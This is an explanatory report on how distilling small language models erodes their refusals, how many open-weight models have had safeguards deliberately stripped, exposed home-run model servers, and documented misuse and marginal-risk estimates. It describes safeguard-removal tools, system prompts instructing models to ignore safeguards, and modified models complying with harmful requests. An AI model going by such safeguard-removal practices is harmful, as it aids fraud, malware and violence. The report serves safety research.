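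The six models that DeepSeek originally distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, are a better test because the teacher was a leading model and many people use the students. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which studies two of them, DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples written by R1. R1 itself had extra reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documents no such training for the students.

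R1 wasn't a very safe teacher either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, recommends that developers who offer the model as a service add a risk control system, so the company evidently did not rely on the weights alone for safety. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from Robust Intelligence, a Cisco subsidiary, and the University of Pennsylvania got R1 to answer all 50 of the harmful prompts they tried.

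Zhang's team, at the telecoms company China Unicom, tested all six distilled models in Chinese and compared them with the ordinary chat versions of the same Llama and Qwen models. These are the averages:

| Response to risky questions | Ordinary chat versions | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Gave a responsible answer | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| Gave a harmful answer | 5.6% | 3.1% |

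The distilled models refused slightly less often and handled the questions less responsibly, but they gave fewer harmful answers. More than half of that reduction came from the smallest pair, in which the ordinary model, a 1.5-billion-parameter specialist in mathematics, gave harmful answers 15.8% of the time and the distilled one 7.1%. Distillation may simply have made such a weak model better at understanding the questions. Harmful answers became more common in two of the larger pairs. The ordinary Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave none, while their distilled counterparts gave them 1.3% and 0.9% of the time.

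DeepSeek seems to have built those two Qwen models from the raw versions, which had no instruction training, according to Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* Zhang's team instead describes the ordinary chat versions as the starting point. If DeepSeek did use the raw versions, the two students never had the chat versions' refusals, so distillation can't have destroyed them. The students still refused about 60% of the risky questions. They must have learned to do so either from R1's answers or from pre-training, since web text now includes many chatbot refusals. If it came from R1, some caution did pass from teacher to student without anyone planning it.

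The questions in the Chinese test are about discrimination, commercial violations and "violation of values", and one of its categories is inciting separatism. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a request for help with a weapon.

Li and colleagues at Huawei reached a harsher conclusion using English-language tests. They compared 32 open-weight models from 13 families and found that the R1-distilled models "consistently underperform their base models" on safety. The R1-distilled family ranked among the three most vulnerable. Li's team based its ranking on each model's worst result under deliberate attack, whereas Zhang's team asked its questions directly, so both findings can be right. Li's team also found no general link between size and safety, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest model of all, so small size wasn't the cause.

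### Harmless training that wears refusals away

Many students start as finished chat models, so they already refuse some requests and could lose that behaviour in training. Budathoki and colleagues tested what happens to these refusals when the training data are entirely harmless. They trained three students on 11,435 examples from a public collection of ordinary instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Each student learned from both reference answers and the probabilities of a larger teacher from the same family.

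As a control, they fine-tuned each student on the same reference answers without a teacher. They then measured compliance with harmful requests on several benchmarks. These included 1,600 test prompts from HarmBench, as well as SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of request that a model might be expected to decline.

| Student and teacher | Test | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
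|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B from 8B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2B from 9B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3B from 7B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

All three students complied with more harmful requests after distillation than before. The Llama student answered roughly 636 HarmBench prompts instead of 195, though not all of those answers would be dangerous, because HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Llama's compliance rose far more on HarmBench than on SORRY-Bench, while the reverse was true for Gemma. On two other sets of prompts, which the models had mostly refused before distillation, compliance rose less, by between 1.5 and 8.3 points.

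Most of the harm seems to come from further training on data in which every request gets a helpful answer, whoever wrote the answers. The control column shows that the Qwen student lost as much safety from ordinary fine-tuning as from distillation, and Gemma lost as much on SORRY-Bench. Only the Llama student, and Gemma on HarmBench, did clearly worse with a teacher. Budathoki's team also tried two other versions of the distillation loss. With both, the Llama student's HarmBench rate rose to about 26%, which is lower than the 39.8% above but still more than double the starting rate.

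Their most surprising result concerns the format of the training text. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The figures above come from training in this chat format. The researchers repeated the training in a plain format without the markers, and again with the teacher reading each example in one format and the student in the other. They always tested the trained students in chat format.

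| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 30.9% | 19.6% | 51.4% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 27.4% | 14.3% | 19.2% |
| Chat | Plain | 11.4% | 26.4% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Plain | Chat | 13.4% | 28.3% | 12.8% | 18.3% |
| No distillation | | 12.2% | 26.7% | 11.6% | 16.0% |

When the teacher and student used different formats, the loss almost vanished, and every rate stayed within 2.3 points of where it started. Compliance rose a little when only the student used chat format and hardly at all when only the teacher did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude from this that the student's format is the main cause, because it shapes the text the student learns from, while the teacher's format changes only the probabilities the student is trained to match.

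But those rises were between 1.2 and 2.3 points, while Gemma's on SORRY-Bench was 35 points when both teacher and student used chat format. If the student's format were the main cause, a student in chat format should have lost most of its refusals whichever format its teacher used. The table better fits the explanation that large losses of refusals require both models to use chat format. The Llama student's 29.8% with plain format on both sides doesn't fit this, but it may be a fluke, since the same student stayed near 12.5% with the two other loss functions. The researchers partly accept this explanation, and elsewhere call matched chat formats "the primary source" of the lost refusals.

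It is unclear why a mismatch would protect a student, but one possibility is that it stops the student from learning much. Fine-tuning in chat format without a teacher took Gemma to 53.2% on SORRY-Bench, but adding a teacher that read plain text held it at 18.3%, even though half of the training signal was the same. The teacher's probabilities may have counteracted the reference answers. A student that hardly changes keeps its refusals but gains little from distillation. The researchers report no usefulness scores for the mixed runs and didn't run them on Qwen, so their experiment can't settle this.

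The researchers do report usefulness for the runs where both formats were plain, and the results support the suspicion. They scored each student by how closely its answers matched reference answers on ordinary tasks. With plain format, Llama got about half of the improvement that chat format gave it, and Gemma and Qwen got less than a quarter. Training Gemma on an even mixture of the two formats recovered nearly all the improvement, but its SORRY-Bench rate still rose to 38.9%. The researchers suggest training in plain format and deploying in chat format when safety comes first, but the developer would then lose much of what they wanted from the distillation.

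They also looked inside the models. For each one, they averaged the internal activations that harmful prompts produced, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference as the direction along which the model tells the two apart. They then compared this direction before and after training with cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. After training in chat format it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. After plain format it was at least 0.97 for all three. This suggests that chat-format training changed how the models recognise harmful requests, as well as the wording of their replies. It explains Gemma and Qwen better than Llama, whose direction moved least although its HarmBench rate rose most.

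A larger model also lost refusals this way. After fine-tuning on the same harmless data in chat format, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. This may have affected the distillation results, because one of the paper's tables describes the teachers as fine-tuned. If the Gemma teacher was fine-tuned this way, its student learned from a model that had already lost many of its refusals.

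### Traits that pass through harmless data

A student can pick up its teacher's weaknesses from answers that have nothing to do with them, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, a model that had been made to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a copy of the original model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student started from different models. A plausible reason is that the teacher's preference comes from a small shift in its weights, and training a model with the same starting weights on the teacher's outputs moves it in the same direction.

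König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how strongly weakened refusals pass from teacher to student. They weakened refusals to several degrees in two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and the researchers trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the answers. They trained a control student on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same questions. The table gives harmful compliance on 100 test prompts and leaves out the mildest weakening, for which the measurements are unreliable.

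| How much the researchers weakened the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| A little | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderately | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strongly | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Most | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

They summarise the effect as a transfer ratio, the student's increase over the control student divided by the teacher's increase over the unweakened teacher. For the most weakened Qwen teacher it is

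(60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4) = 0.61

so the student took on about 61% of the damage. The highest ratio for Llama-2 was 0.32, and its students stayed almost unaffected until the teacher had lost most of its refusals.

With 100 prompts the numbers are rough. The 60%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 69%, but that is still far from the control student's 6%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The teacher's answers might explain it, because they were ordinary text and could have differed in visible ways, such as carrying fewer warnings. In that case some of the transfer would be imitation. The researchers also had no control in which they disturbed the teacher in some unrelated way, which they name as a next step.

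The control students trained on harmless answers written by an identical model, so they had very little to change, and they kept nearly all their refusals. Budathoki's students had to change more to match reference answers and a larger model's probabilities, and they refused less as they did so. The amount a student has to change may therefore matter more than whether the data is harmful, although the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the models and the amount of data.

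This kind of transfer probably matters little for someone who trains a Llama model on Claude's answers, since the two don't share a starting model. It matters more within a model family, where a developer who distils from a modified version of the same model could pass on its weakened refusals, and reading the training data wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Distilling refusals on purpose

The obvious remedy is to put refusals into the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). Their teacher was o1-mini, a closed OpenAI model that answered only 3.1% of harmful prompts on their test. They sent it about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all designed to get past a model's refusals, and trained three open-weight students on its replies. They then tested the students on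 3,150 different prompts, including some in two languages missing from the training data.

| Student | Harmful compliance before | After training on all of o1-mini's replies | After training on its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on a safe model's replies made the students less safe. Llama's increase in unsafe replies was small enough to be chance, but the increases for Gemma and Qwen appeared again when the researchers repeated those runs. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 by hand. GPT-4o called 150 of them unsafe and the human checkers 136, a difference too small to explain Gemma's increase.

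The researchers offer several explanations that could work together. About a third of o1-mini's replies were careful, partly helpful answers to sensitive questions, such as ones about controversial history or unsafe role-play, rather than simple refusals. A student that copies these "boundary responses" may learn to engage with dangerous topics without learning where o1-mini stops. The students may also have amplified the teacher's few failures. They also forgot some of what they had learned, as shown by a drop of between 4.6 and 7.8 points in their scores on a set of school mathematics problems.

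The last column of the table supports the explanation about boundary responses. When the researchers trained the students only on o1-mini's simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma's safety fell less than half as much as before. The smaller dataset may account for part of this, since less training also does less damage to a student's existing safety. The measure counts only answers to harmful prompts, so a student could also improve its score by refusing more prompts of every kind. All three students still got worse at mathematics.

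The Qwen student's results in Swahili show that a low compliance rate can reflect incompetence. Before training, 87% of its replies to the Swahili prompts were nonsense or irrelevant. Training reduced that share by about ten percentage points, although the data contained no Swahili. The share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount because the student had become fluent enough to give harmful answers.

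Reasoning models add a further difficulty, because the student copies the teacher's reasoning as well as its answer. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on safe responses from DeepSeek's R1 still produced harmful answers. The researchers traced this to five risky patterns in R1's reasoning, such as showing no awareness of the danger, or concluding that it should refuse and then answering anyway. Discarding every example with one of these patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data, so they recommend preventing the patterns while the teacher generates its responses.

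Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, got better results by copying much less. Their teacher is the student's own model, which they pushed towards refusing by adjusting its internal activations. This teacher refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so copying all its behaviour would ruin the student. The method works around this as follows:

1. The researchers have the teacher answer harmless requests and find the 50 tokens that its refusing makes much more likely than in the original model.
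2. The student writes its own replies to 100 harmful requests.
3. At each position in those replies, training compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, but only for those 50 tokens.

The loss at each position is the KL divergence with the teacher (p) and the student (q) swapped:

Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the 50 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, which for models like these has more than 100,000. The training leaves the other tokens out of the comparison, so it puts little pressure on the student's ability to write code or do mathematics. The table gives average harmful compliance on seven safety tests and the average score on five tests of general ability.

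| Model | Harmful compliance before | After | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

With SafeSteer, the Qwen models answered about a third as many harmful requests as before, with almost no loss of ability. The smaller Llama model improved modestly and the larger one hardly at all, while a rival method that used far more data reached 2.5% on the larger model. All four models already had refusal training, so SafeSteer strengthened existing refusals. The experiment doesn't show that a developer could transfer a closed assistant's refusals to a model that had none.

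*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) addresses phones that may not have room for a separate guard model. Adding one raised the safety score of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 71% to 99%, but doubled the memory and more than doubled the computation for each token. The researchers instead trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned numbers that the model reads before the user's text, to make the model behave as if the guard were there. On two small models, this recovered part of the guard's benefit, improving safety by 20% while adding less than 10% to the computation.

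A developer can also distil a model for skill and train it for safety afterwards. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom did this with the R1-distilled models, using about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning so that the models wouldn't forget how to reason. Refusals of risky questions rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, above the rate for the ordinary chat versions, and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Programming scores across the R1 models fell slightly, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, and some scores in mathematics and science went up.

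## What is known about misuse of local models

Distillation can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Many people also remove them deliberately, which anyone with the model's weights can do cheaply and permanently. Researchers have fairly good counts of these modified models, but they know much less about who runs them and even less about how much harm results.

### How many modified models there are

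Most counts of modified models are based on Hugging Face listings. According to WXXI News, the site listed over 6,000 models in May 2026 that had been modified with one common technique to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures exclude models modified in other ways.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, gives a more detailed count. The company's researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. They found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repackaged copy is the same model in another format, usually a compressed one that runs on a home computer. Each original had about 2.4 copies on average, so counting every copy as a new model more than triples the total.

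People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months, after an automated tool had made the job much easier. Small models are common targets, and 41% of all entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that fits on an ordinary laptop.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which models people had derived from which others and identified 11,598 "uncensored" ones. They tested 84 of these at random and all 84 produced harmful content, which suggests with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3.5% of the labels are wrong. But they count any model without safeguards as uncensored, including raw pre-trained models that never had any. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories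 advertising uncensored models in late September 2026. A repository is a page holding a model's files, so this total probably includes many copies.

| Source | Period | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models modified with one common technique | Over 6,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original modified models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
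| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Repositories that advertise a model as uncensored | Over 29,000 |

Download figures are weaker evidence. The best-known one comes from a Financial Times investigation, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The maker of one tool for removing guardrails told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He has an obvious interest in making the tool look popular, and his count of models is hard to reconcile with an independent one by 10a Labs, which found only about 1,500 new original models, made by any method, in the months after the automated tool appeared. Either production sped up a great deal in the spring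 or his total includes copies.

Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with over a million downloads each, and one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with more than 19 million. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is an ordinary base model that never had refusal training, and developers use it as a starting point for all kinds of work, so its popularity is almost no evidence of demand for models that don't refuse.

Models labeled "uncensored" may also refuse some unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj, who found that uncensored models answered 74.1% of unsafe requests.

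### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use a modified model or recommend one. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The researchers classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning the developer designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

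Those two classes cover all 1,643 applications, so the researchers classed none as harmless, even though 37% are general chatbots and 16% process documents. The researchers reasonably argue that choosing a model without safeguards is a deliberate decision, but that choice doesn't make a document reader dangerous. A language model also labelled the applications in a single pass, and the researchers neither had people check the labels nor estimated how often they were wrong.

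Published code is evidence of what developers wanted to build, not of how people used it. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each. Only nine were dedicated malware generators.

Outside GitHub, Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models in seven online directories of AI tools, and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Some forum members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots that others sell. This is good evidence that criminals want these models. However, the researchers' four categories of malicious service are hacking help, malicious code, sexual role-play and sexual storytelling. Some of the role-play involves children and is a serious crime, but much sexual fiction about adults is legal, so the total includes lawful adult entertainment.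 The web applications also run on somebody's server, so their users are not running a model locally.

### Lawful reasons to want a model that does not refuse

Security testers need working attacks to check their clients' defenses, and closed assistants may refuse to help, as they refused Hugging Face in July. Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that people should not equate modified models with harmful ones, because refusals also block helpful uses.

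Writing fiction is another reason to use a modified model. Crime and war novels depict murders and atrocities, and a writer may get tired of an assistant that softens every scene or adds a warning. People who study harmful content have a similar problem. Someone building a filter for scam messages or hate speech needs thousands of examples, and an assistant trained not to write such things is a poor source. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told WXXI News that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

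Some people object to the refusals themselves. The toolmaker behind the 13 million downloads told WXXI News that a few companies now decide what is acceptable, creating a "stifling intellectual climate". He compares a language model to a search engine, which criminals also use.

Hunter would probably reply that a search engine doesn't encourage its user. The information that modified models gave alarmed him less than their tone, because some of them praised a plan to build a bomb as a great idea. He worries about what that could do to someone with no other social contact. The modification also removes more refusals than the lawful reasons for it require. A novelist who wants violent scenes, for example, usually gets a model that no longer refuses requests on any subject.

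Nobody has measured how many users of modified models have lawful reasons for using them. Counts of these models also don't include misuse of unmodified ones. CBS News reports that when Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested an open-weight model by asking for help with attacks, the model helped more than seven times as often if the testers claimed to be researchers.

### Servers that anyone can reach

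*Silent Brothers* reports a joint study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. For 293 days, the researchers looked for computers running Ollama, one of the programs that people use to run models at home. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. They found 175,108 computers in 130 countries with Ollama open to the internet.

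The researchers saw 36% of the machines exactly once, while the 13% that they saw more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. The stable population is therefore about 23,000 machines. Home internet addresses change, so the scan may have counted some computers more than once. Another survey, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), reports 320,102 public-facing services, but it covers 15 programs.

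The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the machines, and smaller sizes were nearly as common. Of the formats the researchers recorded, both compressed and uncompressed, 72% used 4 bits. The study is therefore one of the few to look directly at the kind of model that runs on a home computer, although large cloud companies hosted about a third of the machines.

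The evidence about harm comes from the models' standing instructions, or system prompts. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, the researchers could read these instructions for roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could potentially enable harmful activity. Together the two figures come to

0.25 × 0.075 = 0.019

or about 1.9% of all the models. If each machine ran one model, that would be roughly 3,300 machines. Most ran several, so this is only an indication of scale.

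SentinelLABS's own report gives a narrower and firmer count of at least 201 machines, or 0.11% of the total, using standard instructions that explicitly tell the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number could be higher because most instructions were hidden. The 3,300 figure is probably larger because it counts instructions that someone could put to bad use, not only those that tell a model to drop its safeguards. Neither number measures what users asked. A novelist may instruct a model to answer everything, and a criminal can send harmful requests to a model with no special instructions.

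There are two more reasons for caution. People who leave a server open by mistake may differ from those who don't, and careful criminals are presumably less likely to make that mistake. Some of the servers may also be honeypots, which are traps that security teams set to study attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that some machines in Amazon's cloud run suspiciously many unrelated services at once, a common sign of a honeypot.

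The owners of these servers can be victims as well. A stranger who finds an open server can use it to write spam or phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half the machines also advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software and might give a stranger access to the owner's files. SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade told Reuters that some use of these machines was "obviously criminal", but SentinelLABS's report contains no count of such use.

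### Documented cases

The strongest evidence of real harm concerns sexual images of children made with image and video generators rather than language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation legally permitted to examine such material, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that it confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Its analysts observe that offenders prefer open tools on their own machines, mainly because they fear that an online service could identify them.

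Reports containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The total number of images and videos grew much less, from about 7,000 to 8,029, but videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443. The foundation says new open video models may have contributed to the increase in videos, but it doesn't record which tool made each item. Its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The harm is certain and offenders' preference for open tools is well documented, but there is no figure for how much of the material came from local models.

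For language models, the clearest case is the Malian state's SIM-card surveillance system, which ran on local models.

The evidence on malware is weaker than headlines suggest. In August 2025, CyberScoop reported that the security firm ESET claimed to have found the first AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) in real circulation. The sample, called PromptLock, used a model to write parts of the attack as it ran. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* identifies the model as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running locally through Ollama, and explains that the sample came from an academic study, not from criminals.

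The study was apparently *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which concluded that even modest open-weight models could carry out an attack from the first search of a computer to a tailored ransom note. It tested this under controlled conditions, without spreading to other machines or using advanced ways of avoiding detection. Few victims have a 20-billion-parameter model installed, so a real attacker's malware would usually have to contact a model elsewhere. The paper advises organisations to control such outgoing requests.

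Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, identified a real attack of this kind in July 2025. The malware, LameHug, was disguised as official documents in phishing emails and used a language model to write commands for finding and stealing data. According to Splunk, the model was hosted on Hugging Face, so the attackers were using a rented service rather than a local model. PromptLock, which did use a local model, was not used to attack anyone.

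Most of the evidence on fraud is of people asking how to commit it. Research cited by WXXI News describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing the safeguards. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the calls took place or that a local model would have made them more convincing.

Terrorist use is the most alarming possibility and has the least evidence. By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism (2026) had recorded more than 30 public cases of terrorist and extremist use of AI. In October the organisation published tests of more than 130 models. A small Meta model with 8 billion parameters scored 97 out of 100 for refusing dangerous requests, and a modified version scored about 3. But the organisation told CBS News that its score measures whether a model provides what the tester asked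 for, not whether anyone could act on it. Apart from one chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, so the 30 cases can't be counted as misuse of modified models.

LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described Nazi made that chatbot by giving a modified model a persona, and sold access to it for $14.88. The price refers to neo-Nazi slogans. The report is evidence that someone tried to sell extremism this way, but not of how many people bought it. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room also claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States, according to WXXI News. This claim is weak evidence, but security services can't ignore it.

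### Why so few cases come to light

When someone misuses a closed assistant, the provider has a record of it and sometimes publishes what it finds. A local model sends no record to its maker or to anybody else. The number of known cases therefore depends on two things:

known cases = actual cases × share of cases that someone discovers and reports

The number of known misuse cases is weak evidence of how many there actually are, because nobody knows what share comes to light. As an invented example, suppose that ten cases are known for closed assistants and ten for local models. If providers discover and report one case in 20, the ten cases involving closed assistants represent 200 actual cases. If only one local case in 1,000 comes to light, the ten local cases represent 10,000, but if half do, they represent only 20.

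Local misuse mostly becomes known when something leaves the computer. Images circulate and reach the Internet Watch Foundation, malware infects a machine that somebody examines, or a careless owner leaves a server open. In the Mali case, Anthropic learned about the system because a person working on it also used Claude. Police may find other cases when they seize a computer for another reason.

These routes reveal some kinds of misuse more often than others. An abusive image is evidence of a crime however it was made, and analysts can often tell that it was AI-generated. A scam email usually carries no sign of whether a model wrote it, or which one. Someone who privately asks a local model for dangerous instructions and never acts on the answer leaves no trace for others to find. The record is therefore probably least complete for language models. Even for images, the foundation thinks much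 of the material is on offline devices and private networks that it can't see.

Even large download numbers don't show how much local models are misused, because they count downloads rather than users. Some downloads of modified models also come from security testers and from researchers who study such models.

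## How much risk a small local model adds

Known cases of misuse don't show whether local models have increased harm, because some of the same people would have done the same harm with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define *marginal risk* as the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from Wikipedia adds no marginal risk.

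### Attempts, success and harm

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but their comparison fits a simple one:

marginal risk = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose that criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year and 1.0% of the attempts succeed. A new local model raises the success rate to 1.2%, so it adds

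10,000 × (0.012 − 0.010) = 20

successful frauds a year. Now suppose the criminals already had other tools that got them to 1.15%. The new model then adds only

10,000 × (0.012 − 0.0115) = 5

Both cases have 120 successful frauds and differ only in the baseline. Two people who agree about what a model can do may therefore give risk estimates that differ by a factor of four if one compares the model with web search and the other with the tools criminals already use.

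The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a free and private tool might attract new criminals. If attempts rose to 12,000, there would be 12,000 × 0.012 = 144 successful frauds, compared with 115 without the model. Of the 29 additional frauds, 24 would come from the extra attempts.

The baseline also changes with each release. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each model raises the success rate by a further 0.04 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only four frauds a year, but together the five models have raised the rate from 1.0% to 1.2% and added 20 frauds a year. Marginal risk is useful for deciding about one release, but it can understate the combined effect of several.

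Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims a marginal risk to do six things: describe the threat and the likely attackers, establish how much of the harm already happens, list the existing defences, give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say those studies are insufficient to show that open models increased the risk, but don't call them wrong. Their method doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of a release, or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

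### The argument from missing safeguards

The usual case against releasing a small distilled copy of a strong assistant runs roughly like this:

1. The copy has a harmful ability.
2. Nothing stops people from using it.
3. Those people could not get the same help elsewhere.
4. Nobody can undo the release.
5. Therefore the release adds a risk, and the risk lasts.

Nobody can undo a release, because the maker can't recall the copies that people already have. This determines how long a risk lasts but not how large it is. It also weakens the claim about help elsewhere when the next model comes out, because the older models are still available.

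The claim that nothing stops people is nearly true of the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, but other safeguards can still stop the crime. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters look for phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message, and police and banks don't depend on the AI company either. The other two claims, that a small model is capable enough to help and that people couldn't get the help elsewhere, need checking separately for each kind of harm.

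### Biology

The fear is that a language model could coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Exam results make that sound plausible. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now outperform them by up to 60%.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Half the participants, chosen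 at random, could use the internet but no AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though the difference was borderline and could be due to chance. It also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

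Because the control group had the internet, the trial measures marginal risk directly, but it can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers therefore combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after the trial. It estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical single task, the estimate was 1.4. Given the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, the interval implies a rate between 4.6% and 15.5% with AI, so AI may have slightly hindered beginners or more than doubled their chances.

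None of these models was small. A laptop model from the same summer would presumably have helped less, because it knew less. If small models still trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, the laptop models of late 2026 should do at least as well on exams as the models in the trial. But they would still know fewer facts, and even the trial's models struggled with exact sequences.

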